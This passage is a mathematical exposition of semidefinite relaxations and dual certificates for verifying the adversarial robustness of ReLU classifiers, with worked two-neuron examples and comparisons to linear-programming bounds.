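&\operatorname{diag}(P[x^i(x^i)^\top])=\operatorname{diag}(W^{i-1}P[x^{i-1}(x^i)^\top])+b^{i-1}\odot P[x^i],\\
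&\operatorname{diag}(P[x^{i-1}(x^{i-1})^\top])\le(l^{i-1}+u^{i-1})\odot P[x^{i-1}]-l^{i-1}\odot u^{i-1},\\
&P[1]=1,\qquad P\succeq0.
\end{aligned}$$

For $i=1$ the limits $l^0$ and $u^0$ describe the attacker's box. For later layers they are activation bounds, which the verifier must compute beforehand.

The optimum is an upper bound on the true margin $\ell_y^\star$ because every input in the box gives a feasible matrix whose objective value is the network's margin at that input. This matrix is $P=vv^\top$, where $v$ stacks the constant 1, the input and the resulting activations. It is positive semidefinite, and it satisfies every ReLU constraint because each entry equals the product it stands for. It also satisfies the limits, provided that the activation bounds are valid for every input in the box. The relaxation maximizes over other matrices too, which can raise the optimum but not lower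 it.

For the digit classifier with 784 inputs and 350 hidden units, $P$ has 1,135 rows and 644,680 distinct entries. The linear constraints involve the first row and the 182,934 squares and products that occur in the QCQP. Only the semidefinite condition constrains the remaining 460,611 entries. Because one matrix covers the whole network, that condition also links units in the same layer and units several layers apart, which no ReLU equation does.

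### A sphere for the output and a limit on the input

The looseness of the relaxation is easiest to see with Gram vectors. Take a single neuron, $z=\max(x,0)$ with $l\le x\le u$. The matrix $P$ then has the Gram vectors $e$, $\vec x$ and $\vec z$, and the numbers $x$ and $z$ are the coordinates of $\vec x$ and $\vec z$ along the unit vector $e$:

$$x=e\cdot\vec x,\qquad z=e\cdot\vec z,\qquad P[x^2]=\|\vec x\|^2,\qquad P[xz]=\vec x\cdot\vec z,\qquad P[z^2]=\|\vec z\|^2.$$

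In the exact problem, both vectors are multiples of $e$. The relaxation lets them point in any direction, as long as their inner products satisfy the linear constraints.

The ReLU equation becomes $\|\vec z\|^2=\vec x\cdot\vec z$, or $\vec z\cdot(\vec z-\vec x)=0$. Raghunathan and colleagues interpret this as a right angle between $\vec z$ and $\vec z-\vec x$. The points that see a segment at a right angle lie on the sphere that has the segment as its diameter, so $\vec z$ lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to $\vec x$. Completing the square gives the same result:

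$$\Big\|\vec z-\tfrac12\vec x\Big\|^2=\Big\|\tfrac12\vec x\Big\|^2.$$

The linear constraints $z\ge0$ and $z\ge x$ keep only the part of the sphere where the coordinate along $e$ is at least $\max(x,0)$. Zhang's relaxation uses an inequality for the ReLU, which gives the solid piece under this surface, a spherical cap. Both shapes have the same highest point along $e$.

That highest point determines how much the relaxation can overstate the output. The sphere's centre has the coordinate $\tfrac12x$ along $e$ and its radius is $\tfrac12\|\vec x\|$, so

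$$z\le\tfrac12\big(x+\|\vec x\|\big).$$

When $\vec x$ is a multiple of $e$, its length is $|x|$ and the right side equals $\max(x,0)$, so the relaxed output is correct. If $\vec x$ tilts away from $e$ while its coordinate $x$ stays fixed, the vector gets longer, so the sphere grows and the bound rises. For $x\ge0$ the excess over the true output is $\tfrac12(\|\vec x\|-x)=\tfrac12\|\vec x\|(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $\vec x$ and $e$. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) derives this expression as the height of the cap and uses it to explain why constraints that push the vectors towards $e$ reduce the gap.

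The length of $\vec x$ is therefore what needs limiting, and the quadratic form of the input constraint does this. It reads

$$\|\vec x\|^2\le(l+u)\,(e\cdot\vec x)-lu,$$

which places $\vec x$ in a ball with centre $\tfrac12(l+u)e$ and radius $\tfrac12(u-l)$. The ball touches the line through $e$ at the points $le$ and $ue$. At either end of the interval $\vec x$ has no room to lean, whereas near the middle it can lean a long way.

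### The exact boundary for one neuron

Combining the two inequalities gives the largest output that the relaxation allows at each input:

$$z\le\frac{x+\sqrt{(l+u)\,x-lu}}2.$$

The relaxation attains this value when $\vec x$ has coordinate $x$ along $e$ and the greatest permitted length, and $\vec z=\tfrac12(\vec x+\|\vec x\|e)$. This $\vec z$ is the top of the sphere, and its coordinate along $e$ is at least 0 and at least $x$ because $\|\vec x\|\ge|x|$. The pairs $(x,z)$ that the relaxation permits therefore fill the region between the graph of the ReLU and this curve.

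At $x=l$ the square root equals $|l|$ and at $x=u$ it equals $|u|$, so the curve meets the graph of the ReLU at both ends of the interval. The upper edge of the triangle relaxation is the line through the same two points. If $l=-u$, the square root is the constant $u$ and the curve becomes $\tfrac12(x+u)$, which is that line. Otherwise, the square root is strictly concave, so the curve lies above the line everywhere between the ends.

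| Limits on $x$ | Input $x$ | True output | Triangle's upper limit | Shor's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ to $1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $-1$ to $3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.866 |
| $-5$ to $1$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 1.125 |
| $1$ to $3$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.118 |

With input limits of $-5$ and $1$, the output cannot exceed 1, but the relaxation allows 1.125, so there is a gap even when maximizing the output of a single neuron. This happens whenever $u>0$ and $l<-3u$, because the curve's derivative at $x=u$ is then negative and the curve is higher just to the left of $u$.

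With input limits of 1 and 3, the neuron never switches, so a linear program would use the equation $z=x$ without loss. The Shor relaxation still allows an output of $\tfrac12(2+\sqrt5)\approx2.118$ at $x=2$, because $\|\vec x\|^2$ may be as large as 5, although the true square is 4.

The probabilistic reading explains this number. A mean of 2 and a mean square of 5 fit an input that is 1 or 3 with equal probability. A true ReLU would return 1 or 3, with a mean of 2. The relaxation admits an output of about 1.618 when the input is 1 and about 2.618 when it is 3. The product $z(z-x)$ is 1 in the first case and $-1$ in the second, so the ReLU equation $z(z-x)=0$ holds on average. The inequality $z\ge x$ fails when the input is 3 but holds on average, since the mean output is about 2.118 and the mean input is 2.

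Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledge that the linear program is tighter than their relaxation for a single unit. The Shor bound is therefore not guaranteed in general to be at most the triangle bound. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* claims this ordering only for a semidefinite program that also contains the linear program's constraints, which the basic lifting leaves out.

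### Two neurons that share their inputs

The semidefinite condition has an advantage when several units depend on the same inputs. In the small network, the true maximum of $z_1+z_2$ is 2 and the triangle relaxation gives 3, both attained at the input $(1,0)$.

For the Shor relaxation, the constraints on the inputs say that $\|\vec x_1\|\le1$ and $\|\vec x_2\|\le1$. The sphere for the first unit has the diameter $\vec x_1+\vec x_2$ and the one for the second has the diameter $\vec x_1-\vec x_2$. Applying the bound for the top of a sphere to each unit and adding the results yields

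$$z_1+z_2\le e\cdot\vec x_1+\tfrac12\big(\|\vec x_1+\vec x_2\|+\|\vec x_1-\vec x_2\|\big).$$

The two lengths cannot both be large. By the parallelogram law,

$$\|\vec x_1+\vec x_2\|^2+\|\vec x_1-\vec x_2\|^2=2\|\vec x_1\|^2+2\|\vec x_2\|^2\le4,$$

and two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4 have a sum of at most $2\sqrt2$. Since $e\cdot\vec x_1\le1$, the total is at most $1+\sqrt2\approx2.414$.

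To attain this value, the parallelogram's diagonals must be equally long and $\vec x_1$ must equal $e$. Let $\vec x_1=e=(1,0)$ and let $\vec x_2=(0,1)$, a unit vector orthogonal to $e$. The two diameters are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, both of length $\sqrt2$, and the tops of the spheres are

$$\vec z_1=\Big(\tfrac{1+\sqrt2}2,\ \tfrac12\Big),\qquad\vec z_2=\Big(\tfrac{1+\sqrt2}2,\ -\tfrac12\Big).$$

With $\alpha=\tfrac12(1+\sqrt2)\approx1.207$, the inner products of $e,\vec x_1,\vec x_2,\vec z_1,\vec z_2$ give the optimal matrix

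$$P=\begin{pmatrix}
1&1&0&\alpha&\alpha\\
1&1&0&\alpha&\alpha\\
0&0&1&\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\
\alpha&\alpha&\tfrac12&\alpha+\tfrac12&\alpha\\
\alpha&\alpha&-\tfrac12&\alpha&\alpha+\tfrac12
\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $P$ satisfies the ReLU equations. For the first unit, $P[x_1z_1]+P[x_2z_1]=\alpha+\tfrac12=P[z_1^2]$. For the second, $P[x_1z_2]-P[x_2z_2]$ also equals $\alpha+\tfrac12$. The linear constraints hold too, because both outputs are 1.207 and each sum is 1 at this input. All five vectors lie in a plane, so $P$ has rank two. Multipliers give another proof that no matrix achieves a value above $1+\sqrt2$.

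The first row of $P$ contains the input $(1,0)$, at which the true network reaches its maximum of 2. The relaxation therefore finds a worst input here, but overstates the maximum by $\sqrt2-1\approx0.414$. Park and Boyd recommend using solutions of relaxations as starting points for a local search, which for a network is an attack.

The overstatement comes from the entry $P[x_2^2]=1$. In the relaxation, $x_2$ is zero on average but its square is 1, as if $x_2$ were $1$ or $-1$ at random. In the true network, $x_1=1$ and $x_2=\pm1$ would make one output 2 and the other 0, for a total of 2. The relaxed outputs are instead about 1.707 for the unit whose sum is 2 and 0.707 for the other, which total about 2.414 for either sign of $x_2$. Again, the ReLU equations hold only on average.

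The units are coupled even though no linear constraint contains $z_1z_2$. Each unit alone can reach the upper edge of its triangle, because both intervals are symmetric. But the first unit reaches it only if $\|\vec x_1+\vec x_2\|=2$, which requires $\vec x_1$ and $\vec x_2$ to be the same unit vector. Then $\vec x_1-\vec x_2=0$, so the second sphere shrinks to a point and $z_2=0$.

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the coupling by fixing both inputs at $\tfrac12$, where the true outputs are $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, and plotting the outputs that each relaxation permits. The triangle relaxation allows every combination of $z_1$ between 1 and 1.5 and $z_2$ between 0 and 1, so $z_1+z_2$ can reach 2.5. In the Shor relaxation, the parallelogram law limits $z_1+z_2$ to $\tfrac12+\sqrt2\approx1.91$, which is still almost twice the true value of 1. The Shor relaxation is looser at many individual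 inputs than a comparison of the overall maxima suggests.

If each input may vary by $\epsilon$ around zero instead of by 1, the three maxima scale in proportion, to $2\epsilon$, about $2.414\epsilon$ and $3\epsilon$.

### Random weights

In larger networks the difference between the two relaxations can grow without limit. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this with a lemma about networks that have one hidden layer, no biases and $d$ inputs in $[-1,1]$. For any weight matrix $W$ and any output weights $c$, the Shor bound satisfies

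$$\max_P\,c^\top P[z]\le\sqrt d\,\|W\|_2\,\|c\|_2.$$

Here $\|c\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of $c$, and the operator norm $\|W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector.

Their proof works with blocks of $P$, but Gram vectors make it short. Let $S=\sum_i\|\vec z_i\|^2$, the sum of the diagonal entries of $P[zz^\top]$. The ReLU equations turn $S$ into a sum of inner products between outputs and weighted sums of inputs, to which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applies:

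$$S=\sum_i\vec z_i\cdot\sum_jW_{ij}\vec x_j\le\sqrt S\,\sqrt{\sum_i\Big\|\sum_jW_{ij}\vec x_j\Big\|^2}\le\sqrt S\,\|W\|_2\sqrt{\sum_j\|\vec x_j\|^2}\le\sqrt S\,\|W\|_2\sqrt d.$$

The third step applies $W$ to each coordinate of the input vectors separately, and the last uses $\|\vec x_j\|\le1$. Dividing by $\sqrt S$ gives $\sqrt S\le\sqrt d\,\|W\|_2$ (if $S=0$, this holds anyway). The objective is a weighted sum of coordinates along $e$, none of which exceeds the length of its vector, so

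$$c^\top P[z]=\sum_ic_i\,(e\cdot\vec z_i)\le\|c\|_2\sqrt S\le\sqrt d\,\|W\|_2\,\|c\|_2.$$

The argument uses only the ReLU equations and the limit on the inputs' lengths. It never needs $z\ge0$ or $z\ge Wx$.

For the small network, $d=2$ and both norms equal $\sqrt2$, so the lemma gives a bound of $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$. This is looser than the actual optimum of 2.414 but tighter than the triangle relaxation's 3.

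Now let every weight of an $m\times d$ matrix $W$ be $+1$ or $-1$, chosen independently with equal probability, and let the objective be the sum of all $m$ outputs. The linear program gives a loose bound on this network. Each unit has $d$ weights of size 1, so its sum ranges from $-d$ to $d$. At the input $x=0$ the true outputs are all zero, but the triangle allows each to be $\tfrac12d$. The linear program's bound is therefore at least $\tfrac12md$, and it is at most $md$ because no output can exceed $d$.

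The lemma gives a much smaller value for the Shor relaxation. The vector of ones has length $\sqrt m$. A standard result on random matrices says that $\|W\|_2$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt m+\sqrt d$, except with a probability of at most $e^{-(m+d)}$. Inserting both into the lemma shows that, with this high probability, the bound is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt d\,\big(\sqrt m+\sqrt d\big)\sqrt m=m\sqrt d+d\sqrt m.$$

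The lemma's bound is smaller than the linear program's $md$ by a factor of roughly the square root of $m$ or $d$, whichever is less. For large square matrices with $m=d=n$, the norm $\|W\|_2$ is close to $2\sqrt n$, so the lemma's bound is about $2n^{3/2}$. With 100 inputs and 100 units, that is about 2,000, while the linear program gives at least 5,000. With 10,000 of each, the lemma's bound is about 2 million, and the linear program gives at least 50 million.

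Raghunathan and colleagues state that the Shor bound is of the order $m\sqrt d+d\sqrt m$, though their proof covers only the upper limit. The lower limit follows from evaluating the true network at two inputs. The first is any fixed input with entries $\pm1$. Each unit then sums $d$ random signs, which typically gives a value of size $\sqrt d$. About half of these sums are positive, so the total output is of the order $m\sqrt d$. The second input sets each entry to the sign of its column sum in $W$. Column sums typically have size $\sqrt m$, so the units' sums total about $d\sqrt m$, and the ReLUs can only increase this total. The true maximum, and therefore the Shor bound, is at least as large as both outputs. On these random networks the Shor bound is thus typically within a constant factor of the true maximum, whereas the linear program's error grows with the size of the network.

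An objective with only positive weights differs from a margin, in which some activations count for the wrong class and others for the true one. The linear program's bound remains loose with mixed signs. If half of the output weights are $+1$ and half are $-1$, the program can set the outputs with positive weight to $\tfrac12d$ and the others to zero at $x=0$, which still gives $\tfrac14md$. The lemma is unaffected because it depends only on the length of $c$. The assumption of independent random weights is a more serious restriction. Training can keep most units from switching within the attacker's box, and on those units the triangle relaxation is exact while the Shor relaxation may not be.

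## The dual certificate and what it proves

The matrix found for the small network shows that its Shor bound is at least $1+\sqrt2$, but a safety proof requires an upper bound. Every feasible matrix gives only a lower bound on the relaxation's maximum, so a solver that stops early while maximizing over $P$ may report a number below the true margin. Each feasible point of the dual problem gives an upper bound on the margin, together with a proof of that bound. Shor originally posed his bound in this dual form.

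### Weighting the constraints

Take a network with one hidden layer, $z=\max(Wx,0)$, margin $c^\top z$ and inputs between $l$ and $u$. Each constraint of its QCQP gets a multiplier:

| Constraint | Multiplier | Permitted sign |
|---|---|---|
| $z_i\ge0$ | $\mu_i$ | nonnegative |
| $z_i-(Wx)_i\ge0$ | $\nu_i$ | nonnegative |
| $(l_j+u_j)x_j-l_ju_j-x_j^2\ge0$ | $\eta_j$ | nonnegative |
| $z_i\big(z_i-(Wx)_i\big)=0$ | $\lambda_i$ | any |

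An inequality needs a nonnegative multiplier, because a negative one would reverse it. An equation allows either sign, because its left side is zero on the network and stays zero after multiplication. Adding the weighted constraints to the margin gives the Lagrangian

$$\mathcal L(x,z)=c^\top z+\mu^\top z+\nu^\top(z-Wx)+\sum_j\eta_j\big[(l_j+u_j)x_j-l_ju_j-x_j^2\big]-\sum_i\lambda_iz_i\big(z_i-(Wx)_i\big).$$

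For an input in the box and the activations it produces, every added term is zero or positive, so $\mathcal L(x,z)\ge c^\top z$.

Now suppose that a constant $\gamma$ satisfies $\gamma\ge\mathcal L(x,z)$ for all real vectors $x$ and $z$, including those that no run of the network produces. Then $\gamma\ge c^\top z$ on the network. This asks for more than the proof needs, but it turns the condition into one about a single matrix. The difference $\gamma-\mathcal L$ is a quadratic polynomial, and with $v=(1,x,z)$ it equals $v^\top Sv$, where

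$$S=\begin{pmatrix}
\gamma+\eta^\top(l\odot u)&\tfrac12\big(W^\top\nu-\eta\odot(l+u)\big)^\top&-\tfrac12(c+\mu+\nu)^\top\\
\cdot&\operatorname{diag}(\eta)&-\tfrac12W^\top\operatorname{diag}(\lambda)\\
\cdot&\cdot&\operatorname{diag}(\lambda)
\end{pmatrix}.$$

The dots stand for the entries that symmetry determines, and $\operatorname{diag}$ of a vector is the diagonal matrix with that vector on its diagonal. Biases would change only the first row and column.

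The polynomial is nonnegative everywhere exactly when $S\succeq0$. One direction is the definition of positive semidefiniteness. For the other, a vector whose first entry is $t\ne0$ is $t$ times a vector that starts with 1, so $S$ gives it a nonnegative value too. Vectors that start with 0 are limits of such vectors. The best bound of this kind is therefore the optimum of the dual program

$$\min_{\gamma,\lambda,\mu,\nu,\eta}\ \gamma\quad\text{subject to}\quad S\succeq0,\qquad\mu,\nu,\eta\ge0.$$

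The unknowns enter $S$ linearly, so this is again a semidefinite program.

A positive semidefinite matrix has a nonnegative diagonal, so $\lambda_i\ge0$ here, even though the multiplier of an equality constraint can generally have either sign. This is the dual counterpart of the fact that the equality and inequality forms agree for one hidden layer. In a deeper network, a hidden unit with limits contributes $\lambda_i+\eta_i$ to the diagonal, so $\lambda_i$ may be as low as $-\eta_i$ and the two forms can differ.

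In a network with one hidden layer, if $\lambda_i=0$, every entry in unit $i$'s row must be zero. This requires $c_i+\mu_i+\nu_i=0$ and hence $c_i\le0$. Every unit with a positive output weight therefore needs a positive $\lambda_i$, because its linear constraints bound its output only from below.

### The bound as an algebraic identity

A positive semidefinite $S$ is a sum of matrices $g_kg_k^\top$, so $v^\top Sv$ is a sum of squares $(g_k^\top v)^2$. Solving $\gamma-\mathcal L=v^\top Sv$ for the margin gives

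$$\begin{aligned}
\gamma-c^\top z={}&\sum_k(g_k^\top v)^2+\mu^\top z+\nu^\top(z-Wx)\\
&+\sum_j\eta_j\big[(l_j+u_j)x_j-l_ju_j-x_j^2\big]-\sum_i\lambda_iz_i\big(z_i-(Wx)_i\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The two sides are the same polynomial, so they agree for all $x$ and $z$. The squares are never negative. When $x$ is an input in the box and $z$ holds the values the network computes from it, the terms with $\mu$, $\nu$ and $\eta$ are nonnegative multiples of satisfied constraints, and the terms with $\lambda$ are zero. The left side is therefore nonnegative for every input in the box, so the margin never exceeds $\gamma$ there.

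A deeper network needs the same multipliers for each hidden layer, plus a vector $\eta$ for each layer whose activations have limits. The digit classifier has 1,050 multipliers for its 350 ReLUs, 784 for the input box and 300 for the limits on its first two hidden layers. Including $\gamma$, the certificate for one wrong class has 2,135 numbers, whereas the matrix $P$ has 644,680 distinct entries. $S$ can be nonzero only in its first row and column, on its diagonal, and in entries that pair units in adjacent layers.

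### The certificate for two neurons

For $z_1=\max(x_1+x_2,0)$ and $z_2=\max(x_1-x_2,0)$ with both inputs in $[-1,1]$, write $s=z_1+z_2$. An optimal choice of multipliers is

$$\mu=\nu=0,\qquad\lambda_1=\lambda_2=\tfrac1{\sqrt2},\qquad\eta_1=\tfrac{2+\sqrt2}4,\qquad\eta_2=\tfrac{\sqrt2}4,$$

with $\gamma=1+\sqrt2$. The identity then reads

$$\begin{aligned}
(1+\sqrt2)-s={}&\tfrac{\sqrt2}4\,(z_1-z_2-x_2)^2+\tfrac{2+\sqrt2}4\,\big(x_1-(\sqrt2-1)s\big)^2+\tfrac{\sqrt2-1}2\,(s-1-\sqrt2)^2\\
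&+\tfrac{2+\sqrt2}4\,(1-x_1^2)+\tfrac{\sqrt2}4\,(1-x_2^2)\\
&-\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\big[z_1(z_1-x_1-x_2)+z_2(z_2-x_1+x_2)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

To check it by expansion, let $d=z_1-z_2$. Since $z_1^2+z_2^2=\tfrac12(s^2+d^2)$, the last bracket equals $\tfrac12(s^2+d^2)-x_1s-x_2d$. Every term on the right is then a polynomial in $x_1$, $x_2$, $s$ and $d$, with these coefficients:

| Monomial | From the squares | From the input limits | From the ReLU equations | Sum |
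|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $\tfrac{1+\sqrt2}2$ | $\tfrac{1+\sqrt2}2$ | $0$ | $1+\sqrt2$ |
| $s$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $0$ | $-1$ |
| $s^2$ | $\tfrac{\sqrt2}4$ | $0$ | $-\tfrac{\sqrt2}4$ | $0$ |
| $d^2$ | $\tfrac{\sqrt2}4$ | $0$ | $-\tfrac{\sqrt2}4$ | $0$ |
| $x_1^2$ | $\tfrac{2+\sqrt2}4$ | $-\tfrac{2+\sqrt2}4$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $x_2^2$ | $\tfrac{\sqrt2}4$ | $-\tfrac{\sqrt2}4$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $x_1s$ | $-\tfrac{\sqrt2}2$ | $0$ | $\tfrac{\sqrt2}2$ | $0$ |
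| $x_2d$ | $-\tfrac{\sqrt2}2$ | $0$ | $\tfrac{\sqrt2}2$ | $0$ |

Only $1+\sqrt2-s$ remains, so the identity holds.

The three squares come from the optimal matrix $P$. Its Gram vectors lie in a plane, so the five vectors satisfy three independent linear relations:

$$\vec z_1-\vec z_2=\vec x_2,\qquad\vec x_1=(\sqrt2-1)(\vec z_1+\vec z_2),\qquad\vec z_1+\vec z_2=(1+\sqrt2)\,e.$$

If we replace each vector with its variable, and $e$ with 1, we get the expressions inside the squares. These expressions have to vanish on these vectors, because otherwise the relaxation's value at $P$ would be smaller than $\gamma$.

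The identity also shows how much each term contributes to the slack at a given input. At the worst input, $(1,0)$, both outputs are 1 and the left side is about 0.414. The multiplier term for $x_2^2\le1$ contributes 0.354 of this, and the squares contribute the remaining 0.061, up to rounding.

At $x=(1,0)$ with both outputs equal to 1.5, which the triangle relaxation allows, the left side is about $-0.586$. The identity still holds there, but the proof uses the ReLU equations to make the ReLU terms 0, and here those terms contribute $-1.061$, so the identity doesn't determine the sign of the left side.

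### Weak and strong duality

The same algebra works for matrices. Replacing products by entries of $P$ in the identity gives, for every feasible $P$ and every feasible choice of multipliers,

$$\begin{aligned}
\gamma-c^\top P[z]={}&\operatorname{tr}(SP)+\mu^\top P[z]+\nu^\top\big(P[z]-WP[x]\big)\\
&+\eta^\top\big((l+u)\odot P[x]-l\odot u-\operatorname{diag}(P[xx^\top])\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The first term is nonnegative because $\operatorname{tr}(SP)=\sum_kg_k^\top Pg_k$, and the constraints of the relaxation make the others nonnegative. This is weak duality: the value of any dual point is at least the value of any feasible matrix. It gives the chain

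$$\ell_y^\star\ \le\ \text{Shor bound}\ \le\ \gamma.$$

The dual therefore cannot improve on the relaxation. When a matrix and a dual point have the same value, as in the example, both are optimal.

Azuma and colleagues warn that the optimal values of a semidefinite relaxation and its dual can differ for a general QCQP. They rely on a lemma that the values are equal if both problems have optimal solutions and the dual's set of optimal solutions is bounded.

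For the network program the two values always agree, because the dual has points where $S$ is positive definite. To construct one, we set every $\lambda_i$, $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$ to 1, make $\eta$ large enough that the lower right part of $S$, which belongs to $x$ and $z$, is positive definite, and then raise $\gamma$ until the whole matrix is. In a deeper network, we enlarge the multipliers of the limits layer by layer, starting from the last layer that has them. By a standard theorem on semidefinite programs, the values are then equal and some matrix attains the relaxation's maximum. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any multipliers attain the minimum. If the relaxation has no positive definite feasible matrix, the multipliers may have to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches its lowest value.

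### Checking a certificate without trusting the solver

Proving a bound doesn't require the optimal multipliers, so Dathathri and colleagues stop once the bound is good enough, whereas the 2018 work solves the program to optimality.

In the small network, set $\mu=\nu=0$, give both ReLU equations the same multiplier $\lambda$, and let $\eta_2=\tfrac12\lambda$. Completing the squares then gives the smallest $\gamma$ for which $S\succeq0$:

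$$\gamma=\eta_1+\frac\lambda2+\frac{\eta_1}{\lambda(2\eta_1-\lambda)}\qquad\text{for } 2\eta_1>\lambda>0.$$

Every pair $(\lambda,\eta_1)$ in this range yields a valid bound, good or bad:

| $\lambda$ | $\eta_1$ | $\gamma$ | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $1$ | $\tfrac52$ | $0$ |
| $\tfrac7{10}$ | $\tfrac{17}{20}$ | $\tfrac{169}{70}$ | $-\tfrac3{35}\approx-0.0857$ |
| $\tfrac1{\sqrt2}$ | $\tfrac{2+\sqrt2}4$ | $1+\sqrt2$ | $\sqrt2-\tfrac32\approx-0.0858$ |

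The choice $\lambda=\eta_1=1$ proves a true statement, but its bound is not negative, so it doesn't certify the input. The choice $\lambda=\tfrac7{10}$ gives up less than 0.0001 compared with the optimum and uses only fractions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\tfrac{169}{70}-s={}&\tfrac7{20}(z_1-z_2-x_2)^2+\tfrac{17}{20}\big(x_1-\tfrac7{17}s\big)^2+\tfrac7{34}\big(s-\tfrac{17}7\big)^2\\
&+\tfrac{17}{20}(1-x_1^2)+\tfrac7{20}(1-x_2^2)-\tfrac7{10}\big[z_1(z_1-x_1-x_2)+z_2(z_2-x_1+x_2)\big].
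\end{aligned}$$

One can verify this with whole-number arithmetic, without any rounding and without knowing how someone found the multipliers.

For a larger network, a checker takes the weights, the input set and the multipliers, and confirms that the multipliers of the inequalities are nonnegative, $S$ is positive semidefinite, and $\gamma$ is negative. To test $S$, it can eliminate one row at a time by Schur complements. Each positive pivot (the diagonal entry used for the elimination) contributes one square to the identity, a zero pivot is acceptable only if its whole row is zero, and a negative pivot means the certificate fails. If the checker starts from fractions, all its results are fractions too, so the check can be exact, although the fractions may become long. Errors in the solver are then harmless, because wrong multipliers either fail the check or still prove a valid bound.

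A certificate for a deep network also depends on its activation bounds. Suppose a hidden unit's output $z$ is assumed to lie between 0 and $u$. A term such as $\eta\,(uz-z^2)$ is then nonnegative for every input in the set only if $z$ never exceeds $u$. The checker must therefore verify the bounds as well, for instance by repeating the interval arithmetic that produced them.

### Repairing a nearly feasible solution

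At the optimum, $S$ is always singular, because if it were positive definite, one could lower $\gamma$ slightly. Numerical solvers therefore end close to the boundary of the feasible set, and rounding can push an eigenvalue below zero. For example, rounding the optimal multipliers of the small network to two decimals gives $\lambda=0.71$, $\eta_1=0.85$, $\eta_2=0.35$ and $\gamma=2.41$. This cannot be a valid dual point, since $2.41$ is less than $1+\sqrt2$, and the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ is about $-0.0033$.

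Limits on the activations turn such a point into a proof. If the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ is $-\delta<0$, then $S+\delta I\succeq0$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and so $v^\top Sv\ge-\delta\|v\|^2$. Suppose that each activation $v_i$, inputs included, has absolute value at most $R_i$. The diagonal entries of $P$ for true runs are then at most $R_i^2$, and

$$c^\top z\le\gamma+\delta\Big(1+\sum_iR_i^2\Big).$$

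In the small network, each input is at most 1 in absolute value and each output is at most 2, so the factor in parentheses is $1+1+1+4+4=11$. The repaired bound is about $2.41+0.037=2.447$, which still certifies the input with a margin below $-0.05$. Raising $\eta_2$ to 0.355 and recomputing $\gamma$ from the formula for the small network repairs the certificate with a tighter bound of about 2.4143.

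Dathathri and colleagues build the repair into the objective. They shift and rescale the $N$ activations, inputs included, so that each lies between $-1$ and 1, which limits every diagonal entry of $P$ to 1. Let $\theta$ collect all multipliers. In terms of the rescaled activations $y$, the Lagrangian has the form

$$c(\theta)+g(\theta)^\top y+\tfrac12\,y^\top H(\theta)\,y,\qquad\text{and}\qquad M(\theta)=\begin{pmatrix}0&g(\theta)^\top\\g(\theta)&H(\theta)\end{pmatrix}$$

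holds its linear and quadratic coefficients. They add a nonnegative multiplier $\kappa_i$ for the limit on each of the $N+1$ diagonal entries. If $\operatorname{diag}(\kappa)-M(\theta)$ is positive semidefinite, the Lagrangian is at most $c(\theta)+\tfrac12\sum_i\kappa_i$, because no $y_i^2$ exceeds 1. Otherwise, they subtract the negative smallest eigenvalue from every $\kappa_i$, which restores positive semidefiniteness. For all nonnegative $\theta$ and $\kappa$ this yields the bound

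$$f(\theta,\kappa)=c(\theta)+\frac12\sum_{i=0}^N\Big(\kappa_i-\min\big\{\operatorname{eig}_{\min}\big(\operatorname{diag}(\kappa)-M(\theta)\big),\,0\big\}\Big),$$

where $\operatorname{eig}_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. The multipliers in $\theta$ are all nonnegative here because this version states the ReLU condition as an inequality.

The function $f$ replaces the matrix constraint with a penalty, so minimizing it requires only that the multipliers stay nonnegative. Every step of the minimization gives a valid bound. With $\theta=0$ and the best $\kappa$, the bound is the largest margin possible if all activations ranged independently within their limits. For the two outputs of the small network, each between 0 and 2, this would bound $s$ by 4, and the minimization can lower that bound towards $1+\sqrt2$.

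Setting $\kappa_0=2(\gamma-c(\theta))$ and all other $\kappa_i$ to zero makes $\operatorname{diag}(\kappa)-M(\theta)$ equal to $2S$ for the rescaled activations, which recovers the earlier repair. Dathathri and colleagues prove that the other $\kappa_i$ are unnecessary at the optimum, because the Lagrangian already includes the limits. They keep these variables to smooth the optimization, especially in its early steps. A negative eigenvalue raises the bound more in a larger network. With 10,000 activations, an eigenvalue of $-0.0001$ raises it by about 0.5.

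The repair's reliability depends on how accurately the smallest eigenvalue is computed. During optimization, Dathathri and colleagues estimate it with the Lanczos method, an iterative procedure that needs only products of the matrix with vectors. The estimate can lie above the true value, which would make the penalty too small and the bound too low. On one image classifier, the bounds with estimated and with directly computed eigenvalues differed by 0.14 on average. They therefore use a full eigendecomposition for all final bounds. This also runs in floating-point arithmetic, so a fully rigorous proof would have to lower the computed eigenvalue by an upper limit on its rounding error.

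### Limits of the proof

Failing to find a certificate doesn't show that an attack exists. Suppose the true class of the small network scored 2.2 instead of 2.5. The largest margin would be $2-2.2=-0.2$, so the network would be robust. But no dual point has a value below $1+\sqrt2$, so the best bound on the margin would be $1+\sqrt2-2.2\approx0.214$, which is positive and can't certify robustness. A solver can also miss a certificate that exists if it stops too early, for example at $\lambda=\eta_1=1$.

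A certificate covers only the stated set of inputs. At $x=(2,0)$, both outputs equal 2 and the margin is $4-2.5=1.5$, so the network chooses the wrong class. The identity holds there too, but the term with $1-x_1^2$ is now negative. If each input may vary by $\epsilon$ instead of 1, the optimal multipliers for $\epsilon=1$ still prove

$$s\le\frac{1+\sqrt2}2\,(1+\epsilon^2).$$

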